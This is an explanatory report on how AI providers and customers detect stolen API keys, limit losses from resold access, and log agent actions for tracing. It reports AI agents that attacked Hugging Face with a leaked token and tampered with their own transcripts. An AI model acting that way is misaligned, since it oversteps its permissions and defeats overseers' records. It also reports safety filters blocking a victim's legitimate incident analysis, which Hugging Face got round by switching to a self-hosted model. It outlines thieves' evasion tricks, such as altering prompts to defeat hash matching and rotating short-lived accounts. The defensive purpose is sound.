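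Behavioural signals may work best on idle keys. Truffle Security found that the median leaked key that still worked was five years old. Among the accounts behind these keys whose spending it could read, the median had spent three cents in July 2026. A sudden burst of calls from such a key is suspicious, and blocking it would inconvenience almost nobody. In May 2026 Google started blocking unrestricted Gemini keys that had long been dormant.

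The provider can run these checks without reading any prompts, but it needs a history of where and when each customer works, which can reveal a small firm's travel and working hours.

### Comparing accounts with one another

Some thefts show up only when the provider looks at many accounts together. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2026 that thieves sell access to AI models through services that pool stolen keys. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google believes one such service, Jet Night, runs on stolen keys. Such a reseller has to spread its customers' requests over many accounts, so each account may look only slightly busy. But unrelated customers, such as a florist, a law firm and a university, are unlikely to start using the same unusual software, with the same opening instructions to the model, in the same hour.

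If the provider confirms that one key is stolen, it can also use the comparison to search for other keys that the same machines have used. Some of these may belong to victims who haven't noticed the theft.

Legitimate traffic can produce the same pattern. Thousands of unrelated developers use the same open-source coding assistant, which sends the model identical instructions for all of them. Legitimate gateway companies also send many customers' requests from a few addresses. The provider therefore has to know which software and gateways are common, but a reseller can still imitate one of them.

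Comparing prompts across customers is more intrusive than counting calls. A provider can make it less intrusive by storing only a hash of each prompt, a short code computed from the text. Identical prompts produce identical hashes, so the provider can find matches without storing the words. But changing a single character changes the hash, so a reseller can easily prevent a match by adding a random character to each prompt. Software that recognises similar prompts needs more of the content.

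Providers can also set up decoy systems to detect attackers. GameBusiness.jp's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026), a Japanese report on Amazon's findings, describes how one of Amazon's decoys captured the working notes of an attacking AI agent. The agent ran on stolen API keys and searched GitHub and public software libraries for more. A decoy has no legitimate users, so almost any activity on it is worth investigating. It detects only the attackers who happen to find it, but the data they leave on it may identify stolen keys that belong to real customers.

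### Reading what people send

A provider that runs the model can also use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to look for misuse in the requests. If someone using the bicycle shop's account suddenly asks for help breaking into a bank, a thief probably has the key. The classifier can catch a thief even when their network, software and request volume all look normal.

Checking the content of requests can't catch an unauthorized user who asks for ordinary things. People who buy cheap access to a compromised account from a reseller may well use it for homework and programming, and their requests would look like anyone else's.

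Classifiers also flag honest customers doing unusual work. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it submitted the attackers' commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face then moved the work to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. The filters correctly detected attack code but couldn't identify the sender as the victim. A provider that treated such requests as evidence of a compromised account would have suspended the victim's account while it was responding to the intrusion.

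Some customers have agreements under which the provider does not retain their prompts. The provider may still be able to classify each request as it arrives and keep only the result, if the contract allows it. But if the results trigger an alert, the provider cannot read the earlier requests to check whether the alert is correct.

This method intrudes on customers' privacy more than the other three. Stored prompts can contain a business's code, contracts and medical details, which thieves want. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had stolen prompts from three companies that run models for others. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such companies, ruled 125 of its connections ineligible for customers who want no data kept. If a provider keeps prompts for longer to catch account thieves, anyone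 who breaks into its systems can steal more of them.

### Why most flagged keys are harmless

Outsiders can't easily judge how well providers do any of this. OpenAI's two help pages, Google's guide to Gemini keys and AWS's description of its restrictions cover what happens to a leaked key, or what customers should do about one. They don't explain how the companies score sign-ins and calls, and they give no detection rates, false alarm rates or counts of compromised accounts. In a statement quoted in Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access*, a Google spokesperson said that the company detects and blocks leaked keys used in attempts to reach Gemini, but the statement contains no figures. The November reports from Google and Amazon start from attacks that somebody had already found, so they can't show what share goes unnoticed. Providers have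 a fair reason not to publish their thresholds, since thieves would stay just below them, but an overall detection rate would reveal much less.

Even a very good test produces mostly false alarms when compromised keys are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 active keys, of which 100 are compromised. Its test catches 95% of the compromised keys and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 95 compromised keys and about 5,000 harmless ones.

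| Stage | Compromised keys | Harmless keys | Share compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active keys | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first test | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Also flagged by an independent second test | about 86 | about 50 | 63% |
| Also flagged by a second test that repeats 40% of the first one's false alarms | about 86 | about 2,000 | 4% |

The second test in this example catches 90% of compromised keys and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. If it is independent of the first, it reduces the 5,095 flagged keys to about 136, of which 63% are compromised. A small team could examine 136 keys by hand, but the two tests together miss about 14 of the original 100 thefts.

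Working in odds gives the same result. The odds that a key is compromised start at about 1 to 10,000. Each test that flags the key multiplies those odds by the test's catch rate divided by its false alarm rate, which is 190 for the first test and 90 for the second. After both tests flag the key, the odds are about 17,100 to 10,000, or 1.7 to 1.

The multiplication is valid only if a harmless key that sets off the first test is no more likely than other harmless keys to set off the second. Real signals rarely meet this condition, because one innocent event tends to cause several of them. When a customer moves its software to a different cloud company, the network, the country and the software label may all change on the same day. If it moved because business was growing, the volume rises too. The last row of the table assumes that 40% of the harmless keys that set off the first test also set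 off the second. The provider then has over 2,000 keys to examine, and 96% of them are harmless.

A thief who works through the victim's own gateway passes the checks on network, country and device together, so another check of that type would add little. Combining evidence from different sources helps more. For example, a customer's move to a new cloud company can explain a new address and a jump in volume, but it doesn't explain why the customer's key also appeared on GitHub that morning.

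The numbers are also why providers automate their response to leaked keys more readily than their response to odd behaviour. An exact match with a working key leaves almost no doubt that the key is public. The match doesn't show that anyone has misused the key, but the customer needs a new one either way.

### Suspend, limit, ask or notify

Whether to suspend a flagged key depends on how much harm a mistake would do. After the first test in the example, about 53 harmless keys are flagged for every compromised one. Suspending them all makes sense only if the average theft it stops would do more than 53 times as much damage as the average interruption. After two independent tests, the theft has to do only about 0.6 times as much. The harm from an interruption also varies greatly between customers. A provider can suspend an idle key immediately, but it should phone a hospital before suspending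 the key that runs its scheduling system.

Customers complain of wrongful suspensions, though their stories are hard to verify. In *Service Account API keys Disappearing*, an OpenAI customer reports that keys vanished without warning, which disrupted live systems, although the business had kept them in a secure store and never published them. The customer asks for a setting that lets the owner choose between automatic revocation, a notice only, and manual confirmation. Another customer, in *Service account API keys silently disappearing*, lost a key twice and found neither a leak notice nor an entry in the audit log. Neither thread establishes the cause, which could have been a leak that the owner didn't know about or a fault at OpenAI. But if the second report is accurate, the customer couldn't tell whether OpenAI had revoked the key as a protection or an intruder had deleted it.

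OpenAI's staff admit in the forum thread on vanished keys that disabling them can be "a frustrating experience". A notice that says where the key leaked would remove some of the frustration. Users in *API key is leaked*, a thread on Google's forum, found that their Gemini keys had stopped working because someone had reported them as leaked, and at least one user did not know where the leak was. AWS's email to Hercz, by contrast, gave the exact address of the file that contained the key.

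A provider can also keep restricting an account after the customer has dealt with the leak. In *Account blocked from generating standard API keys (AIza...) after leaked key incident*, a developer deleted a leaked Gemini key but then could not create new projects or keys of the old type. Testers were due to try the developer's app that day. The restriction on keys may not be a penalty, because Google now issues the new type to everyone who uses its AI Studio. The block on new projects looks more like one, though AI Studio also normally limits users to ten projects at a time.

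As a compromise, AWS limits a leaked key instead of disabling it. It attaches a "quarantine" policy to the key's user, which forbids a list of actions. AWS told IT Brew for *'DetentionDodger' tool finds leaked AWS credentials* (2024) that denying everything would probably harm the customer's live systems. The quarantine is meant to prevent fraudulent charges, and AWS said it "is not a security tool". The version that AWS last edited in March 2026 blocks calls to the AI models on Bedrock, Amazon's model service. The version in Hercz's test did not list those calls.

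The quarantine still leaves dangerous gaps. A security researcher told IT Brew in 2024 that a thief with a quarantined key could send commands to servers that were already running, and the 2026 list does not forbid this. AWS also cannot quarantine root keys, which give full control of an account. Truffle Security found that one in six of the leaked AWS keys it had collected was a root key.

Asking the user to sign in again is less disruptive than suspending the account, and it works well when the user is a person. A thief with a stolen session cookie probably can't supply the password and the code from the owner's phone. The provider also has to end the existing sessions. OpenAI warns that turning on two-factor authentication does not cancel existing logins, and that logging out everywhere can take up to half an hour. A program can't answer a sign-in request, so for an API key the provider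 has to ask the owner and decide whether to leave the key working in the meantime.

Yankulin notes that Google gives customers 30 days to restore a key they deleted because of a false alarm. If providers did the same for keys they disable themselves, they could act on weaker evidence, although the customer would still lose service until someone restored the key.

Notification alone doesn't interrupt anyone, but the owner has to read the message and act. It can also come late. Truffle Security heard from Google customers who had no warning that their Gemini keys had been stolen until the charges arrived. One was a small business with a $10,000 bill. In *Is there any official staff here?*, someone who had found a batch of stolen Gemini keys wrote that Google had not resolved the problem a month after the report, and that some of the owners still hadn't noticed. AWS and Microsoft give outsiders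 a way to report exposed keys, according to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*.

Prompt notices often fail too. In August 2026 Truffle Security rechecked 10,616 leaked AWS keys that had worked when it first found them, and 88% still did. Of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to ordinary users rather than root, at least 929 carried AWS's quarantine. The researchers could not list the restrictions on most of the keys, so there may be more. Of those 929, 112 carried a version of the quarantine that AWS stopped applying in 2023. AWS had told their owners about the leak at least three years earlier, and nobody had switched the keys off.

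## What a customer can see in its own usage and bill

A customer who misses the provider's warning, or never gets one, can still detect theft from its own usage and bill. The provider has more data, but it has to guess things the customer knows, such as whether the customer recently launched a product or has any reason to use the most expensive model.

### How thieves use and resell access

Security researchers often call the theft of access to AI models "LLMjacking", after large language models (LLMs) and "cryptojacking", in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The security company Sysdig dates the first published cases to mid-2024.

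Some thieves now specialise in collecting keys and others in selling access. Google's researchers call the sellers "LLM Mixers". Pillar Security found a similar supply chain between December 2025 and January 2026, in which one group scanned the internet for exposed AI services. According to Techzine, decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. Because these were attempts on decoys, the count doesn't show how many businesses lost money. Red Sky Alliance says the supply chain's marketplace sold access to more than 30 model providers over Telegram and Discord.

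Jet Night, the reseller that Google believes runs on stolen keys, charges about $60 a month for "unlimited" use of advanced models. Sugue reports that in one incident, a service with this offer passed almost $1 million in model costs to a single company. At that price, a legitimate reseller would need a month's fees from about 16,700 subscribers to cover that usage.

Other thieves use the keys themselves. On 13 November 2026, Amazon published CJ Moses's report *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents* on its security blog. ARTEX is an open-source framework in which AI agents test systems for security flaws. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoys captured working notes from ARTEX agents.

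Heaton (2026), in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*, reports that the agents in the largest campaign, which ran on stolen keys, graded each further key by whether it worked and what it could reach. They rated keys low if they had been public for more than 30 days, but other thieves may be less selective, so an old leaked key may still be at risk. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that Amazon's evidence comes from decoys, not from investigations at victims, so it is better evidence of the attackers' methods than of anyone's losses.

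### What the Google and Mandiant study found

The best evidence on losses is the November 2026 study by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant. It draws on break-ins that Mandiant helped to investigate in 2026, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport that used several cloud and model providers. Its main findings, quoted in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), were fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

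These cases show how large a loss can get, but they are probably worse than average, because businesses usually call in incident responders when a break-in is serious.

It's also unclear how fast the worst loss built up. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, a Russian report on the study, presents the 500,000 calls in under eight hours and the bill of nearly $1 million as a single episode, but Sugue reports them separately. If they were one episode, the thief was spending about $125,000 an hour, or $2 a call, which is high but possible when each request contains a lot of text. But Google's phrase "exceeding $100,000 in a single day" would be an odd way to describe a loss nearly ten times as large. At $100,000 a day, the bill would have taken about ten days to build up.

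None of these three articles says how the victims discovered the theft or how long it took them. On its public channel, Jet Night has admitted to outages, and Heaton reports that Google attributes them to victims noticing the theft and revoking their keys. This suggests that some victims notice, but it doesn't show whether they saw an alert or an invoice. The small business with the $10,000 Gemini bill learned of the theft from the charges.

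### Signs that come before the big charges

Thieves usually test a key before they use it heavily. Antipov describes requests that limit the model's answer to one token, which is a word or part of a word. Such a request costs almost nothing, so it may not be visible in the dollar total, but it still adds one to the number of calls. If no application should be using the key, one call is enough to justify investigating.

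A customer may have weeks to spot a thief's test of a stolen key before someone uses the key heavily. Heaton describes an experiment in which researchers at Stony Brook University put working keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic inside 300 decoy software packages. A bot tried one of the AWS keys 7.86 seconds after publication. The OpenAI keys sat idle for weeks, and then someone used up the balance in under 24 hours. The researchers think that thieves had checked the keys, resold them and held them until a buyer came along.

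A new type of charge is another early sign of compromise. Google and Mandiant advise businesses to treat any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical security incident. If a company has never bought AI models from its cloud provider, even a few cents charged for them is suspicious. New keys and service accounts deserve the same attention, even when they have sensible names. Heaton mentions an intruder who disguised an extra account as an internal billing tool.

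Sugue describes a "burn and rotate" method in which an attacker created and deleted short-lived service accounts while checking the victim's billing page to see how much the theft had cost. Someone who can open that page can probably also find out what spending levels trigger the owner's alerts. A customer who only reviews the current list of service accounts would miss the ones already deleted. A breakdown of the whole month's costs by account would be more useful, if the provider offers one.

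### Alerts and hard limits

A budget alert sends a message when spending passes a set amount, while a hard limit makes the provider refuse further requests. The difference matters most when a thief spends very quickly.

Suppose a business normally spends $3,000 a day on models and sets a hard limit of $5,000 a day. A thief spending $125,000 an hour, the fastest rate that the Google figures could imply, would use up the whole $5,000 in 2.4 minutes. If the business had already spent its usual $3,000 that day, the thief would reach the limit in less than one minute.

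The table shows how much the thief could spend under different controls if the theft would otherwise last eight hours. It leaves out the business's own spending.

| Control | When the theft stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit of $5,000, enforced immediately | After 2.4 minutes | $5,000 |
| The same limit, using figures ten minutes old | After about 12 minutes | About $26,000 |
| Alert at $5,000, using figures one hour old; the owner revokes the key 30 minutes later | After about 1.5 hours | About $190,000 |
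| Alert using figures a day old | The thief has already finished | $1,000,000 |

If the thief spent $100,000 a day instead, the hard limit would stop the theft after 72 minutes. An alert based on day-old figures would arrive after a loss of about $105,000. The hard limit is still far better, but the alert would arrive early enough for the customer to prevent further losses.

A daily limit resets. If nobody revokes the key, the thief can take another $5,000 the next day.

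### What budget settings really do

Many settings called "budgets" only send alerts, and ordinary budgets at AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google let spending continue. In 2025, AWS updated its budget data up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. Azure costs typically appeared after 8 to 24 hours. Google warned of a delay between use and notification, and its cost data could take more than a day to arrive.

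Customers could set AWS to automatically apply a policy that removed permissions when spending passed a threshold. On Google Cloud, they could write a program that disconnected billing from a project, but this also shut down the project's other paid services. Both relied on the same delayed figures, so neither would have reliably stopped an eight-hour theft.

OpenAI and Anthropic sold prepaid credit, which sets a hard limit on spending if the customer leaves automatic top-ups off. Anthropic also let customers set spending limits for separate workspaces.

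Providers change these settings often, so a customer should check the current rules and test the settings. One way is to create a separate project with a limit of a few dollars, send cheap requests until the provider refuses one, and note how far spending went over the limit. If requests keep working past the limit and the provider doesn't refuse any, the setting is only an alert.

### When the limit stops the customer's own service

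The main objection to hard limits is that they can take down the customer's own service. The provider counts the thief's requests and the customer's together, and when the total reaches the limit, it refuses both. An attacker could use up the limit on purpose to cause an outage. Legitimate use alone can also reach the limit. The $5,000 limit in the example is well above a normal day's spending, but a successful product launch could reach it.

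Separate limits for each key or project solve much of this problem. If a thief steals the key for an internal test tool and uses up its limit of $100 a day, the test tool stops but the customer-facing service keeps running. Separate keys also make the clean-up easier. The security vendor Jetstream Security describes a company where an employee had stored AI keys on a desktop computer, including some shared by a whole team. After malware infected the computer, the company replaced every AI key that its developers and agents used, which took a lot of working time and disrupted live systems.

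Restricting what each key can do also seems to help. In the Stony Brook experiment, thieves drained unrestricted AI keys but none of the restricted ones. The test was small and used decoys, but the result fits with resellers wanting keys that can run any model.

Separate limits don't help when the thief takes the key used by the customer-facing service. That key needs a limit high enough for a busy day, and the business has to decide whether an outage would be worse than the bill. For most businesses, a few hours offline would cost less than $1 million. A business that would lose more could rely on alerts for that key instead of a limit, but it would need usage figures that update quickly and someone awake to read them.

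Limits on individual keys also fail if the thief can create more keys. Antipov describes a group that got into a cloud account through a misconfigured service account key, tried to create additional keys and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. So a customer also needs a limit on the whole account, and its applications' keys shouldn't have permission to raise that limit.

### A theft too small to notice

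A patient thief can stay far below any sensible limit, and an agent running on a cheap model could add very little to a victim's bill. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that ARTEX has to connect to an outside model. Cheap models from DeepSeek were the most common on the attackers' installations that researchers examined. The FBI does not say how many of those installations used stolen keys.

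Suppose the same business spends an average of $3,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $400. This means its spending falls between $2,600 and $3,400 on about two days in three. A thief uses $150 a day.

No single day stands out. Suppose the business flags any day when it spends more than $4,200, which is three standard deviations above average. If spending follows a bell curve, it would flag about one day in 740 without the theft and one in 230 with it. Even a flagged day would give the owner little reason to suspect a theft.

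Averaging over many days works better because the daily ups and downs partly cancel out. The uncertainty in the average, called the standard error, is $400 divided by the square root of the number of days, n. The theft equals three standard errors when

150 = 3 × 400 / √n

which gives √n = 8 and n = 64. By then the thief has taken $9,600.

Even 64 days is optimistic, because it gives the business only about an even chance of seeing an average above the three-standard-error line. Raising the chance to about 98% takes nearly 180 days. The calculation also assumes that the business knows its normal average exactly. If it has to compare equal periods before and after the theft began, each must be 128 days long for the same even chance. And if the business grows by 5%, its spending rises by the same $150 a day without any theft.

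Giving each application its own key shortens the time needed to detect a theft. Suppose the business has ten applications that each spend $300 a day and vary independently. The standard deviation of each key's daily spending is then $400 divided by the square root of ten, or about $126. A theft of $150 a day from one key reaches three standard errors in 6.4 days, so the business could detect it after a week, having lost about $1,050. If the applications tend to be busy on the same days, each key's spending varies less and the theft can be detected sooner.

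The gain depends on which key the thief takes. If one large application accounts for most of the variation, with a standard deviation of $380, a theft from its key still takes about 58 days to detect. A theft from a retired application's key is visible on the first day. Watching ten keys also gives ten chances of a false alarm, so the business may want a slightly stricter threshold.

A business can detect misuse more reliably by comparing its own count of calls with the provider's than by comparing its spending with any of these averages. If its software made 41,000 calls yesterday and the provider charged for 43,000, somebody else may have made the other 2,000, however much its spending normally varies. Both counts must treat failed and repeated calls the same way. The comparison will miss a thief who works through the business's own gateway, because the business will count those calls as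 its own.

Decoy credentials can reveal a theft without statistics. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes planting files on servers with decoy cloud credentials that look real and trigger an alert when a thief tries them. A business could leave similar decoys beside its real keys, though a thief who takes only the real key won't set off the alert.

### What no bill can show

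A customer who finds stolen model usage may have found only the least damaging part of a break-in. In one intrusion Sysdig analysed, an attacker entered an AWS account with credentials from publicly accessible storage and moved through 19 identities. The attacker also ran AI models and started servers to train more, and both activities would appear on the bill.

The same attacker also collected stored passwords and keys, system logs, program code and internal files, according to Rescana's *AI-Powered Intrusion Achieves Full Admin Access in 8 Minutes*. Reading these costs very little. A large download might add a data transfer charge, but the charge wouldn't identify the files. Before using the models, the attacker checked that the customer had not switched on logging of model calls, so the bill could show how much the attacker had used the models, but not what for.

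Stolen credentials can also give an intruder access to services that another company bills for, or that aren't billed by use. Microsoft (2026) found that the AI systems attackers had targeted, including gateways, could expose database connection details and let an intruder run automated workflows. An intruder who copies a database password from a gateway can use it without making another model call.

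Many agent products charge a flat monthly fee, so the invoice stays the same whatever the agent does. If someone took over the bicycle shop's agent and had it read the owner's mailbox and write to four hundred customers, the model calls might cost a few dollars. The bill would not show which emails the intruder read or who received the messages.

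## What to record so that an agent's actions can be traced

A business can find out which emails an agent read, and whom it wrote to, only from records it set up beforehand. Robert Saul runs the Amazon team that helps AWS customers during security incidents. He says that when an AI system is involved, customers tend to lack logs of prompts and answers, the history of model versions and traces of agents' decisions. "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist," he warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025), though he gives no figures for how common these gaps are.

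Saul advises businesses to start with what they use their AI systems for, work out what an investigator would ask about each use, find the log that contains each answer, and then practise retrieving the answers.

### Eight questions and the fields that answer them

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent can now refund deposits. On 3 November 2026 a customer emails to cancel a repair and asks for a £60 deposit back. The shop's rules require the owner, Dana, to approve refunds above £50. Dana approves this one, and the agent sends it.

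| Question | What to record | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | Its name and version, and a number for this run | repair-mail-agent, version 14, run 7f3a |
| On whose behalf? | The person who delegated the task, and the limits | Dana; deposits only, up to £100 |
| With which credential? | The credential's identifier, never the secret itself | Payment token pay-03 |
| On what instruction? | The text and where it came from | The shop's standing instructions, version 6; the customer's email |
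| By which tool call? | The tool and its exact parameters | Refund £60 on payment P-5519 |
| On what data? | What the agent read first | Booking B-310 and the email |
| With what result? | The other system's reply | Accepted, refund R-2208 |
| Who approved it? | The person, the time and the text on the screen | Dana, 14:05:40, "Refund £60 to card ending 2291" |

Records of an agent's actions can easily omit the source of the instruction, but without it a business may be unable to tell what kind of incident it has had. In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. If an outsider hid the instruction in an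 email, the action counts as instructed, and the main cause lies elsewhere. An investigator can make this distinction only if somebody kept the email.

Other lists overlap a good deal with this one. The minimum list from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes prompts, outputs, tool calls and searches of the company's documents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes the most developed scheme, a prototype recorder for agents. The scheme also has eight fields, but it separates the action the model proposed from the command that ran. This is worth copying because if the model proposed a refund of £600 and a safety rule cut it to £60, an investigator would want to know both amounts. The scheme also records which rules checked the action and which version of the agent's code was running. It has no separate field for the credential, but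 the shop needs one because a thief may have stolen the credential.

Separate fields make the records much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and then looked for the safety check that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the dedicated field returned just that one. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of separate fields, since the same people wrote the failures and the searches, and a mature audit system would do better than a plain log. The researchers acknowledge both points.

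### One refund in three logs

The shop's software gives each run a number and each action within the run its own number, and sends both numbers with its requests. The refund then leaves the following records.

| Time | Where | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:15 | Provider's log | Service account repair-mail-agent; request q-881; 3,100 tokens in, 240 out; label 7f3a |
| 14:02:18 | Transcript | Run 7f3a; request q-881; read the email and booking B-310; model proposed a £60 refund on P-5519; paused for approval |
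| 14:05:40 | Transcript | Dana approved action 7f3a-04 |
| 14:05:43 | Transcript | Sent refund request 7f3a-04 with token pay-03 |
| 14:05:44 | Payment company's log | Token pay-03; refund R-2208; £60 on P-5519; reference 7f3a-04; accepted |
| 14:05:45 | Transcript | Reply received: R-2208 accepted |

In December the shop's accountant asks what R-2208 was for. The payment company's log has the reference 7f3a-04, which leads to the transcript with the customer's email, the booking and Dana's approval. The label 7f3a then leads to the provider's log, which confirms that the shop's service account called the model at 14:02. If the provider's log can't store a customer's label, the provider's request number, q-881, links the transcript to the log, as long as the transcript contains it.

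Matching records by time alone would not work for a large company, though it would for one with little agent activity. An agent that uses several tools can produce dozens of records within seconds while hundreds of other agents are running, according to *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026). Clocks at different companies also differ slightly.

A thief who has read the shop's transcripts could attach a plausible reference number to a fraudulent refund, so a matching number also needs to be checked against the amount and the payment.

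### How the wrong name gets into a log

A service logs each request under the identity of the credential's owner, no matter who sent it. If Dana had let the agent sign in to the payment company with her own password, the company's log would show R-2208 as Dana's refund. A wrong refund by the agent would then look like Dana's mistake. Dana could also take money and blame the agent, and the log would not show which of them did it. Such a log lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, which means that a party can't credibly deny what it did.

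This often happens without anyone sharing a password. NIST describes agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's login and can do whatever the employee can.

A shared key causes a different confusion, because the log shows that one of the agents using it acted, but not which one. According to OpenAI, many workloads in its research environment shared one Artifactory credential by design before July 2026, and the agents needed only that credential to set up their first message board. Artifactory's log would presumably have shown the same identity for all of them. Revoking a shared key is also awkward, because it stops the agents that weren't involved too.

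The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and credentials. Saul recommends listing every such identity with its permissions, its normal behaviour, a tested way to revoke it and a human owner who understands what the business uses it for.

### Recording who delegated what

When the agent has its own identity, it appears in the payment company's log as repair-mail-agent, but that name doesn't show who the agent was working for. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 extension of the common standard for access tokens, lets a token have one field for the person whose authority it carries and another for the party acting. For the refund, these would be Dana and repair-mail-agent.

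If repair-mail-agent passes the job to a separate refund agent, the new token's actor field can name the refund agent and keep repair-mail-agent's name nested inside it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the whole chain at the time of the call, because the final token may not contain all of it. NIST also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry this information through a series of calls and help keep permissions from expanding along the way.

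More is at stake when the two agents belong to different companies, because each company has a reason to say that the other authorised the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that the requesting company sign a statement of what it has delegated. The record of the action then refers to the exact request in the requesting agent's log.

Even a perfect delegation record can't show that Dana wanted this particular refund, only that Dana allowed the agent to refund deposits up to £100. If a thief steals the agent's token, the thief's refunds appear under the agent's name.

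The approval field doesn't fully solve the first problem, because people may approve requests without considering them. NIST warns of "consent fatigue," in which people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. It compares this with attackers who send sign-in prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. A record that Dana approved 200 refunds in ten minutes is poor evidence that Dana considered any of them, so the shop should also record the text on the screen and the time Dana took to answer. The approval should also carry a digital signature from Dana's own device, as Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest. Otherwise, the agent's software could have written the approval by itself.

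### Where the standards stand

As of December 2026, there is no finished standard for agent identity and logging that a business could require of its suppliers, and NIST's work on one is at an early stage. In its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST raised the right questions but left them open. It asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to connect those actions with a human's authorisation.

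The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. A demonstration project is meant to follow, but in November the notice for a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still described it as planned. The concept paper limits the project's first phase to agents inside an organisation. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which is the harder case and the one that Hugging Face faced in July.

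Some related work is further along. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published version 1.0 of its guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens in September, and a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. Businesses can also use existing standards now, including OAuth for delegated access and SPIFFE for issuing cryptographic identities to programs.

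OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines how software should record its own activity so that one company's tools can read another's records. Its conventions for agents define a type of record, called a span, for each kind of operation: creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development", so the details may change.

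Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions or changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the AI provider. Fngi (2026), a Taiwanese engineer, points out in the blog post *Day 29｜展望* that if a business's dashboard filters by the old name, newer records disappear from it without any error. An investigator could easily mistake the missing records for a lack of activity.

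A more serious weakness for tracing is that software can follow the conventions and still not record which agent acted. Axiom's *Manual instrumentation*, a guide for users of its monitoring service, lists the agent's identifier, its name and the conversation's identifier as required only "when available". None of the four agent fields on Axiom's list records who delegated the task or approved the action, so the shop would have to add that information itself.

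### What AI providers record by default

Most providers record by default that somebody changed a setting or called a model. They are much less likely to give the customer a lasting copy of the prompts. The table shows the settings as of 2025, with one addition from October 2026. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026) reports that Anthropic's customers can now export records of their use of Claude models in OpenTelemetry format.

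| Service and date | On by default | Kept for | Customer had to switch on | Were prompts included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, 2025 | Copies of calls made through the Responses API | 30 days | Audit log of changes to keys, users and settings | Yes in the copies, unless the customer turned storage off; no in the audit log |
| Anthropic API, 2025 | Inputs and outputs, held by Anthropic | Usually up to 30 days | Export of traces (October 2026, beta) | Yes in Anthropic's copy, which customers could not search; some prompt data can go into the export |
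| Amazon Bedrock, 2025 | Who called which model, and when | 90 days | Model invocation logging | Only in the invocation log, which the customer stored for as long as it chose |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI, 2025 | Administrative changes | 90 days | Diagnostic logs of individual requests | No; customers who wanted prompts had to log them in their own software or gateway |
| Google Vertex AI, 2025 | Administrative changes | 400 days | Logs of model calls (30 days unless changed); request-response logging | Only in request-response logging, which wrote to the customer's own database |

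Providers change these settings, and a contract can override them. A business can check what applies to it in a few minutes by making one test call, finding it in each log and noting which of the eight questions it can answer from the entry.

In 2025, Amazon's default log for Bedrock recorded direct calls to a model but not calls to the agents that Bedrock hosted. Customers had to turn on another type of logging to record those calls, and this gap is easy to miss. At least some attackers look for such gaps, as the intruder in Sysdig's case did.

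Even with all logging enabled, an AI provider's log covers only its own service. For example, it can show that the model proposed a refund, but only the payment company's log can show whether any money moved.

### Why a transcript is weak evidence by itself

The transcript is usually the most informative record and the easiest to falsify. The software that runs the agent writes it, often on the same machine where the agent runs commands, so an agent that gains control of the machine may be able to change the transcript. In the July 2026 case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tampered with parts of their own transcripts.

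A transcript can also be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. If the software crashes after sending a refund but before saving the reply, the transcript will have no record of the refund. If an agent starts a second program that sends its own requests, the transcript may contain the command that started the program but none of those requests.

The shop should keep the model's reasoning if its contract allows, and treat it as a lead to check against other records. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder because it varies between models, raises privacy and ownership problems, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Those are fair reasons to keep it out of a record meant to settle disputes between companies, but leaving it out seems a mistake for a business trying to understand its own agent. In July, OpenAI's agents wrote openly that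 they were attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token, and their intentions would have been much harder to establish from a list of tool calls alone.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

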